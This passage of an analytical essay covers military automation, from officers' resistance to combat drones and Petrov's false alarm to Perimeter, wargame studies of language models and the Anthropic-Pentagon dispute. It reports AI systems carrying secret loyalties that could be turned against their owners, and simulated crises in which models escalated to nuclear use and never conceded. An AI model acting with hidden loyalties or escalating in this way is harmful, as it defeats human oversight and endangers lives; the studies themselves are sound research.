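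Commanders' wish for control is one reason, and technology can satisfy it without more automation. When Scharre asked McGrath what he would most want in a future missile, McGrath chose a data link. A link lets a ship update the missile on its target or divert it, so commanders can fire with more confidence. The link need not carry much data. A Pentagon research project on drones that hunt in groups told developers to expect no more than 50 kilobits a second back to the commander, about the speed of a 1990s telephone modem. That is too slow for high-quality live video, but fast enough to send a still picture and receive approval. If the enemy jams even that link, the commander must either let the weapon decide or give up the attack.

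Professional resistance is harder to prove, because officers who dislike a machine can usually give practical reasons as well. The best evidence comes from combat drones. The US military flew the X-45A, a stealthy drone meant to attack air defences, in 2004 but ended the programme in 2006, even though the defence budget was growing fast and thousands of drones were flying over Iraq and Afghanistan. The Navy continued with the X-47B, but scaled back its plans for a successor in 2011 and 2012 and eventually chose a drone tanker to refuel crewed jets. It did so even though Congress was pressuring it and Chinese missiles could outrange the jets on its carriers.

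Scharre blames this reluctance on a culture that welcomed robots for surveillance and logistics but wanted to keep combat for people. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde quote the historian Elting Morison, who called military organisations "societies built around prevailing weapons systems". The resistance delayed combat drones by about two decades but did not stop them. The Air Force is now testing drones that fire missiles. It has accepted combat aircraft without a pilot on board, but still keeps a person in charge of releasing the weapon.

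Officers sometimes resist automation for reasons other than self-interest. In his interview with Rodriguez, Scharre compared today's officers to cavalrymen who disliked tanks, but he also called their doubts about AI healthy because it sometimes makes mistakes. He thinks keeping people in control of war is probably valuable even if machines become better at the thinking.

### Soldiers can refuse orders

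A ruler may want machines because they might carry out orders that soldiers would refuse, and his officers may oppose them for the same reason. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. Even a dictator depends on soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the state and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can withhold cooperation. If AI systems loyal only to him replaced these people, he would no longer need their support. An elected leader could use the same method to stay in power, and a military commander could use it to take power.

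Under the cost rule, the risk of disobedience adds to the cost of using people, just as rivalry does. A ruler who thinks his army might abandon him could therefore prefer machines that obey, even if they are worse than his soldiers at everything else. This incentive does not depend on a foreign rival.

Suppose a ruler needs ten commanders to carry out an illegal order, and each will obey with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The chance that all ten obey is about 35%. If two engineers can give the same order to a force of machines, and each is equally likely to obey, the chance that both obey is 81%. Real refusals are not independent, because one officer's refusal encourages others. That makes a large group of commanders harder to predict, and gives a nervous ruler another reason to rely on fewer people.

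The engineers also show the first weakness in the argument. Machines need people to program, repair and supply them, so a smaller group can still refuse after automation. Ukraine's assault near Lyptsi used no soldiers on the battlefield, but it needed many remote operators, any of whom could have refused to take part. Davidson and colleagues are writing about AI more broadly capable than humans, which might also do much of the support work, but their argument is much weaker for the weapons in service today.

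A ruler also has to trust the software. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so whoever built the machines might be able to turn them against him. He may therefore fear his programmers as much as his generals. Developers could also design the machines to reject orders to attack a parliament, although a ruler who controlled the developers could have that safeguard removed.

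*AI-enabled coups*, a summary by Forethought, the research organisation behind the paper, expects militaries to be cautious about fully autonomous systems but warns that competitive pressure could still lead them to adopt such systems in a rush. That pressure can also help a ruler who wants obedient machines for use at home, because the ruler can point to a foreign rival to justify buying them.

Davidson and colleagues want governments to set rules for their own use of advanced AI, oversee its developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers would make it harder for one person to control every machine. Officers who insist on approving attacks also provide some protection, even when they do so to defend their own jobs, because a ruler then has to persuade them.

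No ruler is known to have replaced his army with machines to prevent disobedience. If rulers already have this motive, it should affect which forces they automate first. A government worried about invasion would send autonomous weapons to its borders, while one worried about its own soldiers would give the weapons to the palace guard and the riot police.

### Refusal or delay

Armed forces have bought large numbers of homing missiles such as the American HARM, which seeks out and destroys radars by itself. HARM flies for only about four and a half minutes, so crews have to fire it at a radar they already know about. The Israeli Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, but it was the only weapon of its kind that Scharre found in service when he wrote *Army of None*. HARM is therefore a weak example for Matthew Hipple, a US Navy officer, who cites it in War on the Rocks' *Autonomy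 Whether You Like It or Not* as a case where autonomy has already won. He argues that military necessity will defeat every objection to autonomous weapons, and compares the objections to a medieval pope's ban on the crossbow, which did not stop it from spreading. That comparison is weak too, because the archer still chose whom to shoot.

None of the four cases refutes the principle on the competition reading, because in none of them did the losers reject an automated method that had clearly beaten theirs. TASM was never used in combat, LOCAAS never entered service, and Igloo White was easy to fool. Automatic loaders have been used in many wars without proving decisively better than human ones. The cases do refute the claim that armed forces automate whatever they can as soon as they can. Most states have also given up anti-personnel mines, which detonate without anyone's approval, but a treaty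 binds them to that decision.

A refusal to automate looks the same as a delay while the original obstacle remains. The only way to tell them apart is to name the obstacle in advance and see what happens once it is gone. The combat pilot and the tank loader both look like cases of delay. In the loader's case, the Army is moving towards an autoloader as weight and crew size become more important.

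The Navy's refusal to let anti-ship missiles choose their targets is the one most likely to last. Sensors and computers have improved enormously since 1994, and the Navy has used them to build missiles that find the ship a person chose. But it has not yet had to choose between human control and losing a battle. A decisive test would need an enemy who can jam every communications link, and software that identifies ships at least as well as officers do in trials with decoys and merchant traffic. If navies then let their missiles choose, the refusal of the 1990s was a delay. The principle is false for this decision if navies still insist on choosing the ship themselves, even after losing battles to a fleet that lets its missiles choose.

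## Decisions to go to war, escalate or use nuclear weapons

Errors in decisions to go to war, escalate or use nuclear weapons can do more harm than errors in any other military decision. A government that lets a machine launch a nuclear attack puts its whole population at risk, a far greater danger than that of a missile choosing its own target and sinking the wrong ship. These decisions are too rare for anyone to measure how often machines get them wrong, so the case for automating them rests on speed and on the idea that an enemy will fear a threat more if no one can call it off.

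### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, and must never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because precautions that help meet one requirement tend to make the other harder to meet.

Suppose a launch officer carries out a valid order 95% of the time and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching without one. Adding a second officer, equally reliable and independent of the first, lowers both probabilities if a launch needs both officers and raises them if it needs only one.

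| Who must act | Launch succeeds when ordered | Chance of an unordered launch |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 95% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Both of two officers | 90% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Either of two officers | 99.75% | About 1 in 500 |

Software that only carries out orders could raise the figures in the middle column even if a leader still made the decision. Automating the decision is a much bigger step, because the machine must determine from sensor data whether an attack is under way.

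### Petrov's alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for a new Soviet satellite network built to detect American missile launches. The computer reported one launch, then four more. Relations with the United States were very bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radars had detected nothing. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflected off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

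Petrov had no authority to launch anything. If he had reported the alarm as a real attack, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to respond, so nobody knows how close the alarm came to causing a war.

He was right to doubt it, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the chance of an attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, and the satellites never miss one but average one false alarm a year. Over 1,000 years, they would raise about 1,000 false alarms and one real one. A machine that launched at every alarm would have a 95% chance of starting a war by mistake within three years.

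If a second sensor, such as ground radar, detects 99% of real attacks and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms, the chance that a confirmed alarm is real rises to about 9%. A third sensor of the same quality raises it to about 91%. But these figures hold only if the sensors fail for unrelated reasons, and one hacker or one shared software fault could fool all three. NTI's *Cyber-Nuclear Fact Sheet* (2022) warns that the systems that detect incoming attacks are vulnerable to hacking.

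Petrov's remark about the five missiles can be added to the same calculation. If 1% of real attacks would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms show so few, the chance that his alarm was real falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50,000. Software could have applied this rule too if its designers had thought of it. The case is therefore weak evidence that people are better at such calculations than machines, and stronger evidence that a person can be useful when a system fails in a way its designers did not foresee.

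The result also depends on the assumed chance of an attack, for which there are no good data. If a frightened government puts that chance at 1 in 10 for the year, it would calculate a 1 in 11 chance that the same satellite alarm is real. Someone would have to give a machine this number, and would be most likely to give it a high one in a crisis.

The human record does not prove much either. NTI reports no accidental, unauthorised or miscalculated nuclear launch since 1945, despite dozens of close calls. By the earlier formula for trials without a failure, 81 years without such a launch are consistent with a yearly risk of up to 3.6%.

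### A computer that measured the danger

The Soviet Union also used a computer to estimate the danger of an attack. The KGB program VRYAN, a Russian abbreviation for "surprise nuclear missile attack", compared Soviet and American strength. The best public account is a 1990 report by the US president's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015. According to the board, the program used about 40,000 weighted pieces of data, chosen based on which factors had seemed decisive in the Second World War. It measured Soviet power against an American score of 100. KGB analysts thought the Soviet Union was safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40, and by 1984 its score was 45.

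Meanwhile the KGB ordered its officers abroad to look for signs of preparation for war, such as lights burning late in government ministries. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said his colleagues did not believe the alarming reports they sent, but sent them because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow took the reports as confirmation and asked for more.

VRYAN could not launch a missile, but its results could make a war more likely by leading Soviet leaders to believe that an attack was coming. A faster computer would not have helped, because it would have processed the same bad reports. The scores could not be corrected from experience either, because a year without an American attack was consistent with a score of 45 as well as a score of 70. Historians disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders expected an attack in late 1983, when NATO practised the release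 of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer.

### A threat that no one can call off

The strategic case for automation starts from a weakness in nuclear deterrence. A government threatens to retaliate if attacked, but retaliating would not restore its destroyed cities. An enemy might therefore gamble that the surviving leaders would choose not to retaliate, or that no leader would survive to give the order.

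The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat can become more believable when whoever makes it gives up the freedom to back down. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes this as constraining one's own future options. In 1960, the strategist Herman Kahn took the idea to its extreme with an imaginary doomsday machine, a computer that would destroy all human life if it detected a nuclear attack on its owner. The machine would be frightening and cheap for what it did, and no argument could stop it from retaliating. Kahn rejected it because nobody could control it and a malfunction would kill everyone.

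According to Payne, survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. But a nuclear threat may not need much more credibility. Suppose an attacker gains *G* if the victim does not retaliate and loses *R* if the victim does. The attacker should expect a net loss when the chance of retaliation is above *G*/(*G* + *R*). A chance above 10% is therefore enough to deter an attacker that would lose nine times what it hopes to gain, and a chance above 1% is enough if it would lose 99 times as much.

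Automation also adds a risk of launching by mistake, which could outweigh this small benefit. Suppose it halves the yearly chance of an attack, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. If a war started by mistake is as bad as one started by an attack, automation reduces the total danger only if it adds less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of a mistaken launch each year. Engineers would need about 6,000 years of operation without a mistaken launch to show this with 95% confidence.

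The need for speed is also a weaker argument for automation than it seems. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president might have only six minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of attack. In *War on the Rocks* in 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an automated American response system because new missiles were shortening that time. But a state with missile submarines at sea does not have to launch before enemy missiles land, because the submarines will survive to retaliate. By waiting, it may lose some land-based missiles and headquarters, but that is far less than it would lose by launching at a false alarm. The pressure to automate is greatest for a state whose whole arsenal could be destroyed in one attack.

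### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closer than any other state is known to have come to automating retaliation. Its Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", entered service in the mid-1980s. Most accounts describe a sequence like this:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, ground shocks and radiation.
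3. The system checks whether it can still communicate with the General Staff. If it can, it does nothing.
4. If it cannot, the authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If the launch goes ahead, special rockets fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Accounts differ about the fourth step. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on the system, said the officers in the bunker had to make the decision, and planners had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Others have described a system that could complete the sequence alone once someone had switched it on. Yarynich's account is more detailed, but outsiders cannot check it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but little is publicly known about its present design.

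Even in Yarynich's version, the officers would have little information. Cut off from headquarters, they would depend on the same sensors whose readings had triggered their authority. They could still refuse, as soldiers did in Moscow in 1991, and a refusal would defeat the purpose of a threat meant to be impossible to call off.

Perimeter was also a poor example of Schelling's idea, because the Soviet Union kept it secret, and a system can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. Yarynich argued instead that leaders who knew retaliation was assured could wait for proof of an attack rather than launch on the first warning. This is the best argument for such a system. Sensors that detect nuclear explosions on home soil should give far fewer false alarms than satellites that look for distant launches, so automating the response to explosions might make leaders less hasty when satellites report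 a launch.

The United States solved the same problem differently. From 1961 to 1990 it kept an aircraft in the air at all times, with a senior officer on board who could send launch orders if an attack destroyed the headquarters on the ground. This made retaliation likely without a system like Perimeter. A state whose forces can survive an attack can leave the decision to people without being at a disadvantage against a rival with an automatic deterrent, so the competitive pressure to automate is much weaker here than between two guns aimed at each other.

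### Language models in simulated crises

No government has publicly proposed letting a language model decide whether to start a war. But staff already use such models to help prepare military plans, and the options the models generate could influence leaders' decisions. Researchers have therefore tested how the models behave in simulated crises.

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of a language model play eight invented countries. They repeated the exercise with five models that are now long out of date, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and that a few of the resulting arms races ended in nuclear use.

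In another 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. Payne says the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say only that they can be. Both say that changes in the scenario altered the models' choices.

Payne, who teaches at King's College London, then ran a more elaborate experiment with three newer models. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 played 21 games as leaders of two invented nuclear powers modelled loosely on the Cold War rivals. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents,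 the simulation sometimes replaced a choice with a more extreme one, and only the side that had made the choice was told.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games.

| Share of the model's games in which it... | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
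| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of force only 25% of the time.

The last row of the table includes accidents. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. Payne writes in his main text that GPT-5.2 reached it twice only because the simulation made its choices more extreme, but in three footnotes he says that GPT-5.2 chose it. The discrepancy matters because Payne concludes from the accidents that the model's training still restrained it under extreme pressure.

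GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when the game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Even so, testing the model only in open-ended games would have made it look far more restrained than it was under a deadline.

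The rules of the game explain much of the high rate of nuclear use. In each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. The models were also given descriptions of the leaders they were playing, including one risk-taker fond of dramatic gestures. Payne replies that different models played very differently with the same descriptions. This is good evidence that the descriptions did not determine the outcome, but all three models might have been less violent in a game that rewarded compromise.

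Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, used a simpler design in August 2026. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, five times each, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. The models chose to threaten nuclear use much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

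The two results differ partly because one counts games and the other counts single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two choices per turn. If each choice had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games of that length would include at least one. Payne's rules and the growing hostility within each game could account for much of the remaining difference.

The models' inconsistency is the most worrying result for anyone who wants advice from them. The same model's five answers all agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% they included both a nuclear threat or strike and a non-nuclear option. Some of this variation came from the test, which shuffled the options each time and used a setting that makes answers vary. But a leader who asked only once wouldn't know that the next answer might be different. Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint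 either, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers in crises and also chose nuclear use most often.

The models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. On average they chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, but about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some, such as Pakistan, threaten to use nuclear weapons early in a war.

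Neither experiment from 2026 included human players, so they can't show whether people would have been more restrained under the same rules. The questions had no correct answers, and no lives depended on the models' choices. A military system would also have its own instructions, documents and tools, which could change its behaviour. The experiments do show that good behaviour in one kind of crisis is weak evidence of good behaviour in another. A government would have to test a model in the crisis it was actually facing, which it can't do in advance.

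### What machines fighting machines can settle

Automation elsewhere affects strategic decisions even when people still make them. In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) argues that wars settle disputes partly because people die in them. If machines do the fighting, governments may start more wars, and those wars may be less likely to settle disputes.

His argument builds on a theory of war as failed bargaining, in which most disputes end in a deal because fighting is expensive for both sides. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and war would cost each of them 20. State A thinks it has a 60% chance of winning everything, while state B puts A's chance at 50%. A expects 40 from a war after costs, so it will accept any deal that gives it more. B expects 30, so it will give up as much as 70. Both therefore prefer any deal that gives A between 40 and 70 to war. If machines cut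 the cost of war to 2 each, A will insist on at least 58 and B will offer no more than 52, so the same small disagreement about A's chances leads to war.

Fighting normally ends such a disagreement by revealing how strong each side is and how much it is willing to suffer. A battle between robots reveals strength but little about willingness to suffer, because a government that sends machines has risked only what it can replace. The side whose robots lose can build more instead of giving in. In Gartzke's example, bombing wrecked many of Saddam Hussein's palaces in 1991 but did not make him leave Kuwait, which took a ground invasion.

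The winner must then choose between accepting modest terms and inflicting a kind of harm that the loser cannot ignore. Gartzke expects both sides to be more tempted to attack civilians when few soldiers are left on the battlefield. He cites the Allied bombing campaigns of the Second World War, which began with plans for precise attacks on military targets and ended with the destruction of cities.

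Gartzke's argument applies less to conquest than to coercion, which needs the loser's consent. A robot army that occupies a province settles who controls it without the former owner's consent, and Gartzke expects cheap ground robots to make occupation easier. Machines could also be so expensive that a government's willingness to lose them in war would show how much it cares about the outcome. No war has yet been fought without human combatants, so his evidence consists of analogies.

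If he is broadly right, the decision to end a war is especially hard to automate. A computer can calculate that one side has lost its weapons, but the war continues until that side's people or leaders accept defeat. Automating engagement decisions would also change strategic ones, because a leader who risks no soldiers has less reason to hesitate before starting a war.

### Promises to keep people in control

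During the Cold War, American leaders assured the public that a person would always control the use of nuclear weapons (Hill and Gerras, 2024). In its 2022 nuclear strategy, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year.

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first joint statement on the issue by the United States and China. It was not a treaty and did not provide for inspections.

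By the summer of 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had said in some form that people would remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues, who cite the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

The 2022 American promise covers actions that inform the decision, so it should apply to software that judges whether a warning is real. But the Lima statement mentions only the decision itself. A president who had six minutes to decide and saw only a machine's assessment would satisfy it, and so, arguably, would the duty officers in Perimeter's bunker. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) found little clarity about national positions or the meaning of terms such as "human control".

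Governments would also find it hard to check that their rivals were keeping an agreement to restrict AI, as Lin (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. Lin suggests that states could limit themselves instead. Trust may also decline. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the United States, China and Russia all want to upgrade their arsenals, including with tactical weapons for regional wars.

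Self-imposed limits on automation are more plausible for nuclear launch than for most military decisions, because they do not depend on trust between rivals. A state whose nuclear forces can survive an attack gains little by letting a machine decide to launch them, even if its rival has done so, and a mistaken launch would bring retaliation on its own cities.

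## Laws, treaties and company limits on automated force

Except in nuclear launch, a state that doesn't automate its decisions to use force may lose battles, so something has to keep it from automating them. The law of war, domestic rules, companies that refuse to sell, treaties or public opinion might do this. The fourth premise of the argument about war is that none of them is strong enough.

### What the law requires of an attacker

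The law of war sets three main rules for attacks. Most states accepted them in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the basic rules as binding custom.

- Distinction: an attacker may aim only at military objectives, at fighters, and at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting.
- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
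- Precaution: an attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target and limit harm to civilians, and must call off an attack that turns out to break either of the other rules.

Suppose a lorry loaded with shells stops beside a market. Software estimates that a strike now would kill 12 shoppers, while waiting for the lorry to reach open road would kill nobody but carry a 20% chance of losing track of it. Machines may come to make such predictions well, but whether 12 deaths are excessive for one lorry of shells is a judgment, and the law sets no ratio for making it. The duty to take precautions probably requires waiting here. If the lorry were about to supply a battery shelling a town, though, a commander would have to weigh the lives of the shoppers against those of the townspeople.

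Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether a machine can satisfy these rules or a person must apply them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could obey the rules better than soldiers do, because they feel no fear or anger and can hold fire even when doing so risks their own destruction. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants, partly because they cannot read subtle signs of what people intend. This part of the dispute is about performance, so tests could in principle settle it for a particular weapon in a particular place.

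A second objection, which would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake, is that the law places its duties on people. The 1977 protocol addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and only people can owe a legal duty or go to prison for neglecting it. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual also treats the rules as duties of persons, but it allows a commander to meet them by activating a weapon he has good reason to trust. Both sides hold a person responsible but disagree, as the ICRC and Sari do, about whether he can complete his legal judgment before he activates the weapon.

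When an automated weapon kills someone unlawfully, nobody may be guilty of a crime. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, describe an accountability gap in which legal responsibility does not match moral responsibility. If a drone mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, its commander may have relied on good test results, and its programmers may have finished their work three years earlier. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so a court might convict neither. The state would still be responsible under international law, but states seldom pay compensation for such errors unless they choose to.

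The law of war contains no general ban on autonomous weapons. It prohibits weapons that cannot comply with it, which rules out many uses among civilians today, but it rules out fewer uses as machines improve. Attackers are also the first to judge whether their own attacks comply. For example, military lawyers reviewed the school in Minab before American missiles hit it.

### American rules and their authors

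Directive 3000.09 does not ban any weapon either. It requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that testing has been realistic and that lawyers have approved the weapon. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. The directive is an internal order, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

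The directive that requires appropriate levels of human judgment stayed in force after Hegseth's AI memo of January 2026, and Bloomberg still described the requirement as current policy in June. Human Rights Watch reads the memo as having "apparently removed" the requirement, but its effect was probably less direct. Hegseth made rapid adoption the priority, which gives officials a reason to treat the review as an obstacle even though they still have to carry it out.

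Weaver (2026) reports in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that in June President Trump told the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. He also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The officials who must write the new safeguards are therefore also under orders to speed up the weapons those safeguards would slow down.

Congress could make the rules harder to change. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would turn the directive's review into law. It would also give "appropriate levels of human judgment" a more definite content, which the phrase has always lacked. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require that:

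- operators can supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control
- the system keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets
- the Pentagon's operational testers check it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts
- the Pentagon collects failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one repository
- no AI or autonomous system makes the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

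Only the last of these is a prohibition. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its testing rule would depend on an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. Still, several of the requirements address failures described earlier. A record of the software's reasons might show whether Maven first proposed the school in Minab as a target or only repeated an old entry, and a working manual override might have saved the crew of the F-18.

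The bill then stalled in the Senate. A motion to begin debate failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, and the Senate had not taken up the bill by mid-November, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 to 212. In late November, leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a compromise, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. If they fail, both bills expire on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Jack Reed, whose proposal supplied much of the Senate text, is in line to chair the committee that wrote it. The rules could therefore return in 2027, but the president could veto them.

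On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, as The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reported. A memo that day set October 2027 as the target for establishing it. The next day, the Army ordered faster fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate bill would authorise a similar command, though by December Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described the final bill's backing for one as doubtful.

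Such a command may matter more in the long run than any single rule. Officers have often resisted machines that threatened their own branch, but a command with its own generals, budget and career paths would give some officers a professional interest in automation.

### China's five conditions

China has taken a friendlier public position on a ban. In 2018 it said it supported banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, and in a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five features:

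1. It is lethal.
2. No person intervenes at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and develops beyond what people expect.

On the usual reading, a weapon would be banned only if it met all five conditions. A drone that searches a district on its own and kills whoever matches its profile would be acceptable as long as its owner could recall it. Hardly any army would want a weapon that met all five, so China could sign such a ban and give up almost nothing.

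The United States refuses to support a ban on autonomous weapons but has published its procedure for approving them. China supports a ban, but only on a category so narrow that almost no weapons fit it, and has published no comparable procedure. American officials therefore have little information about how China's forces would restrain their autonomous weapons. That uncertainty may affect the pressure that rivals put on each other more than either country's declared policy does.

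### Anthropic's two restrictions

In 2026, the most direct attempt to stop the Pentagon from using AI in autonomous weapons came from Anthropic, one of its suppliers. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. Six months later, the Pentagon insisted on access for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This is Anthropic's own account, from a court petition summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

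Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give up the last two. Part of his objection was that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, an objection that better technology could remove. The company also held that a person should make the final decision to use force.

On 27 February 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He quickly signed a contract with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use" of its products. The war with Iran began the next day, while Claude was still in use inside Maven.

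Formal notices followed on 4 March under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court. No American company had publicly received this label before, and the laws behind it aim to protect military systems from sabotage and infiltration by enemies. The two cases went in opposite directions:

| Date in 2026 | California case | Washington, D.C. case |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Judge blocks the designation for the time being | |
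| 8 April | | Appeals court refuses to suspend the designation |
| August | Judge finds illegal retaliation and strikes the designation down | |
| 25 September | | Appeals court upholds the designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |
| 18 November | | Government urges the full court to refuse |

The government argued that the dispute was about contract terms, not Anthropic's opinions. It told the court that the restrictions left the Pentagon unsure how it could use Claude and might disable military systems during operations, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). This is a serious argument, because a commander cannot rely on software if its maker might decide during a battle that he has broken its terms.

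The majority in Washington accepted it. The law they applied covers suppliers who might sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it, and they read "manipulate" to include arranging or controlling how a product works. On that reading, the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude counted as manipulation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

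Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Anthropic says the majority's reading would make nearly every government contractor a potential risk. That seems right, since every software maker decides what its product will refuse to do. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company and had no articulable basis for believing it would sabotage its model.

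The dispute was unresolved in late November. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports the government's view that the case raises no legal question broad enough to justify a rehearing by the full court. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed panel rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

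### When a rival will sell

Anthropic kept its restrictions, but they did not bind the Pentagon for long because OpenAI was willing to sell without them. A limit set by one supplier delays a determined buyer only until the buyer can switch suppliers. The switch took the Pentagon months, and it was still removing Claude from its systems in September.

A limit shared by all suppliers would be stronger but is unlikely to last. If five companies could each meet the Pentagon's needs, and each independently had a 70% chance of refusing, the chance that all five would refuse is 17%. In practice, one company's refusal can embolden staff at another to demand the same, but punishing the first company discourages others from refusing. The Pentagon could have just stopped buying Claude. It also forbade its contractors to use Claude in their work for the department, which gave other companies more to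 lose by refusing. Anthropic's executives said the designation could cost billions of dollars.

Even if all the large AI companies agreed to limit military use of their models, many weapons would be unaffected. The device that guides a Ukrainian drone over its last 500 metres comes from a small specialist firm and does not need a model like Claude. Armies can also download openly published models, and nobody can then enforce the terms of use.

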